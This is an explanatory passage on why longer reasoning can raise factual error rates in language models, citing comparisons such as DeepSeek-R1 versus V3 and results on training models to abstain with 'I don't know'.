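Longer reasoning can lead to more factual errors when a model lacks the facts and its training rewarded only the final answer. Li and Ng compared models with and without large-scale training in reasoning. On HaluEval, DeepSeek-V3 picked the correct answer 70.6% of the time, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, did so 51.8% of the time. They read 200 of the questions that only V3 had answered correctly and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. They argue that rewarding only the final answer does not penalize false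 steps and provides no training signal when every attempt is wrong.

This doesn't always happen. In the same study, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests. Some of the apparent damage may also come from scoring. A small model trained on R1's reasoning scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing between two answers should give about 50%, so it may often have failed to answer in the expected form.

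The length of a model's reasoning doesn't by itself show whether more thinking helps, because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. A tester can instead compare short and long reasoning on the same question, separately for facts the model can produce on request and facts it can't. The evidence suggests that longer reasoning helps when the model can produce the fact and leads it to invent more support when it can't. Gekhman and colleagues found that selecting only reasoning whose stated facts were all true would raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points over ordinary reasoning, so even a perfect reward for true facts might bring only a modest gain on simple questions.

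### Whether abstention training helps here too

A model trained to say "I don't know" improved a great deal on the incomplete problems of Tong and colleagues, which suggests that refusal examples help with misread questions.

| Qwen3 8B | Score on incomplete problems | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7% |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Also rewarded for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
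| Rewarded for asking, conditional answers and declining | 51.7 | 91.5% |

Training to abstain achieved about 90% of the full method's improvement, and 72% with the 14B model. The full method's remaining lead may be partly due to the scoring, which uses the same order of preference as that method's training.

Abstention works here because none of these problems has a unique answer, which can be inferred from the text. If the model has learned about both Boardwalk clubs, saying "I don't know" prevents a wrong answer, but the model could have answered correctly after asking which club the user meant. And if it confidently interprets the question as being about the Sheffield club, there is no uncertainty to trigger abstention.

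Abstention can help with snowballed errors if it comes early enough. A model that writes "I don't know when the club opened" has no false date to build on, so one refusal may prevent several later errors. This fits the results of Ren and colleagues, who found that rewarding refusals reduced wrong answers but rewarding true facts did not. Training on new facts can help in the same way if the first error came from a missing fact. But if the model knew the opening date and wrote the wrong one, a refusal would withhold a fact it could have given, and training on the date would teach it something it already knew.
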